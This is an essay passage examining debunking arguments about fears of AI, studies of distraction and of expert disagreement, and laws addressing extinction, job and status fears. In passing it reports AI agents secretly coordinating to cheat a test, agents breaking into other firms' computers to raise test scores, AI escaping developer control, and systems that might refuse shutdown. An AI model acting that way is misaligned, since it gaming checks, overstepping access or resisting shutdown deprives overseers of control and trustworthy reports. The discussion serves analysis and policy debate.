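Support for restricting AI doesn't show which fear is behind it, but some commentators claim to know. They say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, or that it comes from the wounded pride of people who prize intelligence. Others see the fear of AI as a disguised fear of capitalism, or as prejudice against beings unlike us. Most of these claims address why people are afraid, but not whether they have reason to be.

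### What a debunking argument has to show

A debunking argument attacks a belief by pointing to what causes people to hold it, without offering evidence that it is false. To work, it needs two premises:

1. People hold the belief because of some cause, such as pride or self-interest.
2. That cause would have led them to hold it whether or not it was true.

If a motive explains why people hold a belief, and they would hold it whether or not it were true, then the fact that they hold it is no evidence for it. Critics often show only the motive. A man who sells burglar alarms has an obvious motive to believe that burglary in his town is rising, but he may also read the police figures every month and change his mind when they fall. To discredit his opinion, a critic has to show that he would say the same if burglary were falling. Even then, the critic still needs the police figures to find out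 whether burglary is rising.

The same point holds for warnings about AI. Suppose a listener thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being real, and then hears an expert warn of it. If the expert would give this warning nine times in ten when the danger was real and three times in ten when it wasn't, the listener should raise her estimate to 25%. If his pride would make him give it nine times in ten either way, she has learned nothing and should stay at 10% rather than drop to zero. Many motives have a weaker effect. If he would still warn of a real danger nine times in ten but give a false alarm six times in ten, his warning should move her to 14%.

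People who warn of extinction usually give reasons, and their motives don't affect whether those reasons are good. Pointing out a motive can therefore do more to undermine the percentages that experts give in surveys, which the public has to take largely on trust, than the argument that AI could take over, whose premises anyone can examine. People who aren't worried can have motives too. An executive whose shares would fall if governments restricted AI has a motive to find the danger far-fetched, but he may still be right.

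### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The complaint about distraction became common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from articles and interviews of this kind:

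1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, and helps companies to turn public discussion towards the future. It also leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts people from that harm.

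This argument is about the fear's effects, and the danger could be real even if the conclusion is true. A patient can be having a heart attack even if treating it leads the doctor to overlook a broken wrist.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of the first premise lacks evidence. They find it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and that rapid development then increased worry about extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, but they usually played down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity, since concern about one danger of a technology can make people curious about the others. They concede that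 some measures compete. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers. That is a motive, but it doesn't refute the paper, just as it wouldn't refute a warning about extinction. A better reason for doubt is that a handful of laws shows only that politicians did not ignore present harms. Politicians might have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

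*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested the claim on individual readers. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

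Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential threats.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
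| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many, a few would probably look significant by chance.

The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although this effect was also not significant after the correction when the June participants answered on a ten-point scale. The only result that looks like distraction came in May, when people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The larger June sample showed no such drop. A rough calculation from the published figures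 puts the true June effect between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely there. But the May sample was half British, and its participants each rated only one statement of each kind rather than all of them, so the two results may not be strictly comparable.

Job losses were among the immediate harms that worried participants most, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Reading about extinction therefore doesn't seem to make people stop fearing displacement, at least not immediately. But participants read only five headlines in one sitting, far fewer than people see over years of news, and the experiments took place two years before the Hugging Face attack.

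Institutions may be easier to distract than individuals. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a ministry with ten AI specialists has to decide what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made well-documented harms less visible.

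### Wounded pride

The charge of wounded pride resembles Freud's explanation of why people resisted Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis. Applied to extinction fear, it goes roughly like this:

1. The people who warn of extinction prize intelligence and owe their own standing to it.
2. A machine more intelligent than they are would wound their pride.
3. They mistake this humiliation for a danger to everyone.
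4. So their fear of extinction is really a fear of losing status.

The first two premises are plausible for many AI researchers, and Lee Sedol's retirement shows how much it can hurt to lose to a machine. But the third needs support, because hurt pride can have the opposite effect.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) listed objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, and concludes, "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing said that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer this superiority to be necessary, because then humans could never lose their position. He expected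 the feeling to be quite strong in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it.

Someone who needs humans to be superior may refuse to accept the first premise of the argument for takeover, that AI could surpass humans. Their pride would make them less afraid of extinction. If pride can make one researcher panic and another scoff, we can't predict a researcher's reaction just from knowing that she is proud of her mind. A critic who attributes the fear to pride has to explain why pride led to fear in some people and disbelief in others.

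Some well-known cases don't fit the charge that fear of extinction disguises hurt pride, either. Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton spent their careers on machine intelligence, and both came to see machines as acceptable heirs to humanity. Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to spread the fear of extinction, yet he thinks people could live very well in a world where machines did almost everything better. If pride were behind his fear, that world ought to appal him. Three people can't settle the question, and no experiment so far has compared the pride of people who fear extinction with that of people who don't.

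A different kind of vanity might explain the fear better, since researchers feel very important when they believe their field will decide humanity's fate. But this vanity could also lead them to believe that AI will cure every disease, so it explains why they expect huge consequences better than why they expect bad ones.

Turing thought the "Heads in the Sand" objection needed no refutation because it contains a wish but no argument. He suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. He did answer the theological objection, which holds that only humans can think because God gave souls only to them. Although he suspected that this view was popular because it flatters people, he asked whether an almighty God couldn't give a soul to an elephant, or to a machine, if he saw fit. Today's AI sceptics also deserve to have their arguments answered, whatever their motives. LeCun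 may or may not have some attachment to human superiority, but his doubts about large language models are technical, and only technical arguments can answer them.

### A fear of capitalism

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, starts from an example of Elon Musk's. An AI has the task of picking strawberries, keeps improving itself, and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the planet with strawberry fields. Chiang asks why so many technologists find this believable. His answer is that they already know organisations that behave this way, because they run them. Put as premises, the argument is:

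1. Technologists imagine that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal without limit.
2. The idea of superintelligence is so vague that they could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems.
3. Their own companies pursue growth without limit.
4. So the AI they fear is an unconscious portrait of their companies and doesn't reflect a real threat.

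Chiang thinks the fears are "probably genuine". He considers whether technology companies spread them to distract from their own conduct, but points out that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from doing so, was quite complacent about AI.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies that anyone can find resemblances like these. In his parody, nuclear physicists saw their discoveries lead to a letter to the president, then a weapons project, and then the destruction of two cities. They imagined that atoms behave the same way, and so came up with the chain reaction. The parallel doesn't make chain reactions any less real. Alexander also warns against telling people that they are projecting their own faults onto others. If a woman says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may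 decide that she is the one who hates them, and then learn that the husband has been abusing them.

Chiang's history is also open to question. Slate Star Codex points out that the argument about superintelligence came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer, and that the billionaires took it up later. Getting rich in Silicon Valley can't explain why people believed the argument before the billionaires did.

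The resemblance between companies and dangerous AI may even count against Chiang's argument. If both are systems that pursue a goal without regard for the other things people value, the damage companies do is a reason to expect similar trouble from AI.

Several commenters complained that Alexander's post hardly addresses Chiang's second premise. The usual answer to that premise is instrumental convergence, since even a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would benefit from more computing power. But Chiang can reasonably doubt that real systems will have such single-minded goals.

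Chiang has also argued against the danger directly. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he wrote that the idea of programs designing ever better versions of themselves looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. This is the right kind of argument, because it is about AI rather than the people who fear it. But it has become harder to sustain since he made it in 2021, because AI companies now use their own models for a growing share of their research.

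In the same year, Chiang made a broader claim in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, which the blog kottke.org excerpts in *Ted Chiang*. He said that most fears of AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked listeners to imagine the whole world run on the principles of a country like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would then worry much less about any new technology, because the pressure on companies to cut costs, rather than the technology itself, puts people out of work.

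Chiang's test works like the one in which the translator had to imagine keeping her income for life. Much of the fear of displacement would probably fade if every country were like Denmark, so it is reasonable to call it a fear of capitalism. It is still a fear of AI, because AI would enable companies to do without the workers.

The other two fears would remain. A generous welfare state would not protect anyone from extinction, or help a Go champion who no longer sees the point of being the best human player. In Jacobs's survey, status-driven workers were more common in Denmark than in the United States, which suggests that a strong safety net doesn't stop people from caring about their standing. Chiang said "most fears", so these exceptions don't refute him, but they limit what his test can explain.

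Capitalism might also contribute to the danger from AI, because companies competing for profit may release systems before making them safe. Someone who believes this can fear both capitalism and AI. *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, a forum post about an article in a socialist magazine, presents the argument that AI could cause extinction as serious and criticizes the left for mostly failing to engage with AI.

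### Prejudice against machines

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, the economist Robin Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it. By this he means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination because its members seem dangerously different. He blames the fear partly on prejudice against metal minds and partly on a general fear of change, which grows because nobody knows what future AI will be like. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in this way:

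1. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems much more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. In fact, AI systems are no more likely than future humans to do or be any of this.
3. So the greater fear of AI is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

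This argument's second premise is a claim about AI, which a bare appeal to motive lacks. The fear is mistaken if that premise is true, whatever caused the fear. But if the premise is false, people have a good reason to fear AI more, which can explain their fear without prejudice.

Hanson expects AI systems to behave much as humans do, because companies will design them to fit into jobs and social roles that humans have shaped, and will keep testing them because they are liable for the harm their products cause. He also argues that most people obey the law more from fear of punishment and disapproval than from altruism, and he expects the same pressures to work on AI. A group that seized everyone else's property would have to worry about becoming the next victim. He adds that most working adults don't gang up on the retired and take their savings, though they already could.

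Carlsmith thinks this part of the case needs more argument. A system that fits into the human economy need not have humanlike values, just as an employee can do excellent work for a company he despises. Laws protect people from AI only as long as somebody can enforce them, and that may become impossible if AI systems hold most of the physical power. Retired people are safe partly because the police, the army and most voters would take their side.

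Hanson's other line of defence is that future humans will be stranger than people expect. Human values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he thinks competition and chance changed them more than careful reasoning did. If our distant descendants' values would horrify us anyway, it seems arbitrary to fear only machines whose values would horrify us. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but replies that if Hanson is right, people who care about the future have reason to worry about their descendants as well, and no reason to worry less about AI. He admits that he is uneasy about trying to control what future beings will value, and thinks people who want to shape the values of AI should be too. But this argument is only about whether the future will be good. It has little bearing on the fear that AI will kill people alive today, because our descendants' values would not do that.

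Carlsmith also questions whether fear of someone different has to be prejudice. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, Bob is different, and it's reasonable to keep him away from power. Even people who reject prejudice have to treat some differences as morally important, or they could not explain why it is fine to eat apples but not babies. The people Hanson criticises also tend not to exclude AIs from moral concern for being made of metal. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, is generally willing to care about the welfare of AI systems that can feel, whatever they are made of.

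De Freitas and colleagues' experiments suggest that the wider public is less open-minded. Some people who tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity may well be expressing a dislike of machines, but that would have to be shown separately, and it would not be evidence for or against Yudkowsky's arguments.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends a part of Hanson's view that he thinks the essay leaves out. He argues that AI systems might be divided among themselves, whereas people who fear AI tend to imagine all AI systems on one side and all humans on the other. Clever people have never joined forces against everyone else, although they might win, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AI systems might be just as divided, and any system that planned a revolt would risk exposure whenever it told another.

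The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI systems can coordinate in secret more easily than the comment implies. But about 500 of the agents did not take part, and agents that can agree to cheat on a test may still disagree about overthrowing humanity.

### What the arguments turn on

Another way to look for disguised fears is to examine what people disagree about. If the dispute over extinction were really about pride or politics, one might expect the two sides to differ in their values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Many AI researchers and executives have been interviewed on the show.

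The researchers used language models to break each guest's case into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. The models also added premises that a guest seemed to rely on but hadn't stated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic, including arguments by guests who had never met, and identified where each pair disagreed. The researchers call a disagreement a root if it would remain after the others were settled.

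Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The table shows the share of root disagreements of each type. The figures in brackets show that type's share of all premises, which is roughly the share we would expect if people disagreed equally often about everything they mentioned.

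| | Extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

The 33% for values in the last column is a share of all disagreements in that debate, not only the root ones. In the debates about extinction and jobs, the guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, most obviously whether new work will replace the old as it has in the past.

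Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about whether AI will harm human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who is optimistic about AI companions, says they can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that, but he prefers real human contact and doubts that an artificial substitute is worth having. Still, causal claims were the largest source of disagreement here too. With only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions to compare, the larger role of values and definitions was not statistically significant.

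These results make it less likely that the dispute over extinction is really a moral one, but they can't rule it out. Koçak and colleagues analysed what guests said, which they acknowledge may not match the private reasoning behind an opinion. They assume that speakers mean to be coherent, but not that they are honest. A researcher whose pride was hurt would be unlikely to say so on a podcast, and might well make a gloomy forecast instead. Others could still check that forecast, whatever his motive.

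The analysis contains even less about status fear. Of the three debates, the one about companionship comes closest, because people who turn to AI for company may need each other less, but being needed is only one kind of status. None of the debates was about whether humans will mind losing their rank as the most intelligent species, so the podcast provides no evidence on whether arguments about that would depend on values, forecasts or something else.

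## What each fear asks of policy

Governments have to write laws about AI before researchers settle what it will do. By December 2026 they had passed some measures, rejected others and left many as proposals. Most of these address only one of the three fears. For example, an audit checks whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while a monthly payment would help a clerk whose wage is falling.

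### Slowing and checking AI developers

People who fear extinction mostly want powerful systems to arrive later, or only after someone independent has checked them. But a company that slows down alone may achieve little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each can win customers by racing if its rival slows, and would lose customers by slowing if its rival races. So both race, even though neither wanted to.

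In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about this problem. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development across the industry, but did not ask for a pause. Signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and almost 10% of Anthropic's, according to a rough count in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post that reprints the letter. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

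The most obvious tool is a limit on computing power. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could in principle count the chips and check what they are running. The limit would need regular tightening because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. In December 2026 no binding international limit existed, but a single government can already hold back a company. According to Fortune (2026), export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

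Some politicians want the companies to act without waiting for a treaty. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called on the companies to set up a joint pacing framework immediately. But rivals who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, as one of the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter also mentioned.

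Audits are less ambitious, and Illinois has gone furthest with them. The state's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026), will require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes these risks as mass casualties or property damage to which a model materially contributes by helping with weapons, attacking on its own or escaping its developer's control. Such an escape is close to what people who fear an AI takeover have in mind.

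Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will also have to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Its main weakness is that auditors will check whether a company has kept to its own plan, so a company with a lax plan could pass every year.

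The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins (2026) put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million in Europe and $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois.

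The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. These are the strongest legal powers of their kind in the West, but they cover only the European market, so a model barred from Europe could still escape from a data centre in Texas.

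President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It also does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

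CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after meeting officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could start work under the accord a year before Illinois requires one, but a company that disliked the findings could dismiss the auditor without breaking any law.

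### Replacing lost wages

People who fear displacement need different policies, most of which were proposed before modern AI. Wage insurance, for example, pays part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. The United States ran a small scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. If the new job paid less than $50,000 a year, the government covered half the drop in pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. On those terms, a translator who went from $55,000 to $45,000 would get $5,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. But the wider programme that included the scheme has admitted no new workers since it lapsed in July 2022.

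Wage insurance helps only if there is another job to take. Retraining has the same limit, and someone must also predict which job to train for. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 lists retraining displaced workers among its priorities, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. Such programmes have a mixed record. A large randomised evaluation by the research firm Mathematica, published in 2017, found that access to federally funded training did little to raise people's earnings over the next 30 months. Courses designed with employers in a particular industry have done better. But no course will help for long if AI becomes able to do the new job before students finish training for it.

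People would receive a basic income whether or not they found work. No country pays one that its whole population could live on, though there have been many trials. In one of the largest, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than people in a comparison group who received $50 a month. That is a small drop, but people who know the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs.

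The cost is a bigger obstacle. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost more than $3 trillion a year, over half of what the federal government now collects. Most federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which would bring in less if wages fell. A government that paid a basic income because AI had displaced workers would therefore have to fund it from something other than taxes on their wages.

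A small tax on automation would prevent only the automation that saves very little, which on Acemoglu and Restrepo's account is the kind that hurts workers most. The insurance clerk in the earlier example costs $200 a day. If the government charged $10 a day for any program that replaced her, a program that costs $195 would cost $205, so the insurer would keep her. A program that costs $22 would cost $32, and the insurer would still replace her.

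Officials would struggle to decide when a machine has replaced a worker, though. Spreadsheets replaced some bookkeepers, but a firm that has used them from the start may never have had a bookkeeper to replace. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. A simpler reform would be to stop taxing machines more lightly than labour. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the American tax system taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

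If income moves from work to capital, the public could also own some of the capital. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have produced. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaska's constitution protects the fund but not the payments. Alaskans can vote their governors out, and many Alaskans have jobs. People who lived entirely on such a dividend would have far more to lose from a cut and, with no jobs to strike from, fewer ways to resist it.

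California passed several laws on AI at work in 2026, but none of them stops an employer from replacing people. From January 2027, SB 951 adds to the notices employers already have to send before a mass layoff. If technology is wholly or substantially the cause, the employer must name the occupations affected, the tasks it is automating and the type of technology (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). This would help researchers who now have to infer AI's effects from payroll records. It would miss the young people whom firms never hire, because the notices cover only layoffs.

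The best known of these laws is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) explains that "you can lose a job to AI," but a human has to make the decision. A manager who reads the figures and decides to give a whole claims department's work to a program has complied with the law. The law protects workers and their income from mistaken or careless dismissals, but it doesn't protect the occupation.

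### Reserving a place for people

Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the union federation that sponsored SB 947, said it would protect "the dignity of work" (California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026)). By her description, the law responds to the fear of losing status as much as to the fear of losing pay. Laws can affect how institutions treat people and who gets to do certain work, but they can't preserve humanity's rank as the most intelligent species without stopping AI from becoming more intelligent.

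A right to a human decision is the most direct example. Europeans have had one since 2018 under the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Under California's version, which applies from July 2027, an employer that relies primarily on a system's output to dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't do so, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also notify the employee that it relied on the system and name someone to contact.

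Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That bill covered hiring and promotion as well as dismissal, and contractors as well as employees. Workers can't sue under the version he signed themselves. It carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and a union contract can waive it (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

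Other Californian laws reserve some professional judgements for people. Clinics and hospitals may not let AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Lawyers may not hand core legal work such as drafting briefs entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. These rules preserve the need for doctors and lawyers, whether or not legislators intended this.

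Labels on AI output help people whose buyers care that a person made the work. Someone who prefers human paintings, for example, can use labels to find them and pay more for them. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video. Labels don't help workers such as translators if their clients don't care whether a person did the work.

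American copyright law gives companies a financial reason to employ people. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his own program as its sole author, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. The court relied on the wording of the statute, which, for example, ties the length of a copyright to the author's life. A studio that releases a film with no human author can't stop anyone from copying it. But the rule allows people to use AI as a tool, so one person who selects and reworks enough of the material may secure the copyright on work that once required a team.

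Film and television writers won a stronger version in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. The Writers Guild of America's new contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer. A studio that gave a writer an AI-drafted script had to say so, and it could not pay or credit her less because the draft already existed. It also could not force her to use AI. The writers were able to protect both pay and credit because studios still needed them. That contract expired on 1 May 2026, and a union has to win such terms again each time it bargains.

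People can also be needed outside paid work. In Britain, someone who looks after a sick or disabled person for at least 20 hours a week can get credits towards a state pension. In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a larger scheme, a "participation income" for everyone who contributes to society through work, study, care or volunteering. Such support is small today, but it meets people's wish to be useful better than most of the other measures, because a frail father really needs the person who looks after him.

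### Should the law protect pride?

There is a strong case that the law should not protect people from wounded pride. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who lose in fair competition have no right to be spared disappointment, and that society should intervene only when the winner used force, fraud or treachery. Few people would say that Lee Sedol had a legal claim against Google DeepMind after its program AlphaGo beat him at Go.

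Protecting one person's standing also tends to harm somebody else. If only qualified translators could sell translations, beginners who can now do the work with a program could not. The harm to patients could be more serious. If AI alone missed five cancers in every thousand scans, but seven when doctors were free to overrule it, a rule giving doctors the last word would leave two more cancers undetected in every thousand scans. Such a rule would be very hard to defend if its purpose were to protect doctors' self-respect.

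However, most of the measures above have other justifications. Labels give buyers information they want. A human review can catch errors. Copyright exists to encourage authors, and a program doesn't need encouragement. One way to test a rule is to ask whether it would still make sense if nobody's pride were at stake. The restriction on lawyers might pass because AI systems have invented court cases, though it would be harder to justify if they stopped doing so.

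Dignity is different from pride. Suppose a company dismisses a woman after 20 years without any person looking at her file. Even if the decision was accurate and a human manager would have made the same one, she could still complain that her employer treated her as not worth ten minutes of anyone's time. Her complaint doesn't depend on humans being cleverer than machines or on her being better than other workers, so it would be just as strong if AI surpassed everyone. The right to a human decision is easier to defend as a protection of dignity than as a defence of human superiority, but only if the reviewer actually reads the file.

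### The measures compared

| Measure | Example and status in December 2026 | Extinction fear | Displacement fear | Status fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for a pause | "Pacing the Frontier" letter: a request | Buys time if governments use them | Delays new systems, not existing ones | Delays the loss of rank |
| Audits | Illinois SB 315: signed, audits from 2028 | Helps if companies' own plans are strict | No help | No help |
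| Voluntary controls | White House accord: auditors due by 31 December | Helps while companies cooperate | No help | No help |
| Powers over models | EU AI Act: enforceable since August 2026 | Helps within Europe | Little help | Little help |
| Wage insurance | US trade scheme: closed to new workers since 2022 | No help | Softens a move to worse-paid work | Keeps some people in work |
| Retraining | US AI Action Plan: a stated priority | No help | Helps if the new job lasts | May restore a useful role |
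| Basic income | Trials only | No help | Replaces income, not bargaining power | Little help |
| Automation tax | European Parliament rejected it in 2017 | Little help | Discourages automation that saves little | Keeps a few roles |
| Shared ownership | Alaska's fund: pays dividends | No help | Replaces income while politicians allow it | Little help |
| Right to a human decision | California SB 947: from July 2027 | Little help | Prevents some mistaken dismissals | Protects respectful treatment |
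| Labels on AI output | EU AI Act: duties since August 2026 | No help | Helps where buyers prefer human work | Preserves credit for human work |
| Human authorship | US copyright law: in force | No help | Gives studios a reason to employ people | Preserves authorship |
| Union terms on AI | 2023 Hollywood writers' agreement: expired May 2026 | No help | Protected pay | Protected credit |
| Support for unpaid work | British carers' credits: in force | No help | Adds to pensions | Helps people who want to be needed |

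### Where the remedies conflict

Some remedies for one fear make another feared loss more likely, which is worse than leaving that fear unaddressed. Successfully making AI safe may be one such remedy.

Research that makes AI follow instructions also makes it more useful to employers, which can threaten jobs. The insurance program that undercut the clerk cost $22 for 100 claims, and $20 of that went on correcting its mistakes. If engineers made it do exactly what the insurer wanted, the cost would fall to $2, and the insurer would pay the clerk no more than that for the same work. Unreliability also protects jobs because few companies would hand their accounts to agents that might break into another firm's computers to improve a test score. Once the agents stop doing this, companies can use far more of them. Not all safety work threatens jobs. Checking whether an AI will help with pathogens,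 for example, doesn't make it better at processing insurance claims.

Making AI obedient may also make it more useful to a dictator, since a perfectly obedient machine would fire on a crowd if ordered to. Developers could design AI to refuse such orders, but they would then have to decide which orders it may disobey, and a system that can refuse a general might also refuse an engineer who tries to switch it off. People who fear a tyrant therefore want AI to be able to refuse some orders, while people who fear an AI takeover want it to stay under human control.

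A basic income could pay the translator as much as her clients did, but it wouldn't make anyone need her work. Many of the status-driven workers in Jacobs's survey would have used a guaranteed income to look for another job or start a business. That works while employers and customers still want what people can offer. If AI had taken most work, the payment would arrive when the better positions had gone. Atkinson's participation income is meant to make people needed by requiring them to contribute, but officials might invent contributions for them to make. Someone who files papers that nobody reads still isn't needed, like the brother whose sister asked for a scarf only to keep him busy.

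Roles reserved for humans can become equally empty. A manager who has to confirm 60 dismissals in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the system is usually right and disagreeing takes extra work, she will probably learn to approve. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people generally can't do the job these policies give them, because they defer to the machine too often or overrule it at the wrong moments. Requiring human oversight may also shift blame to the overseer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled.

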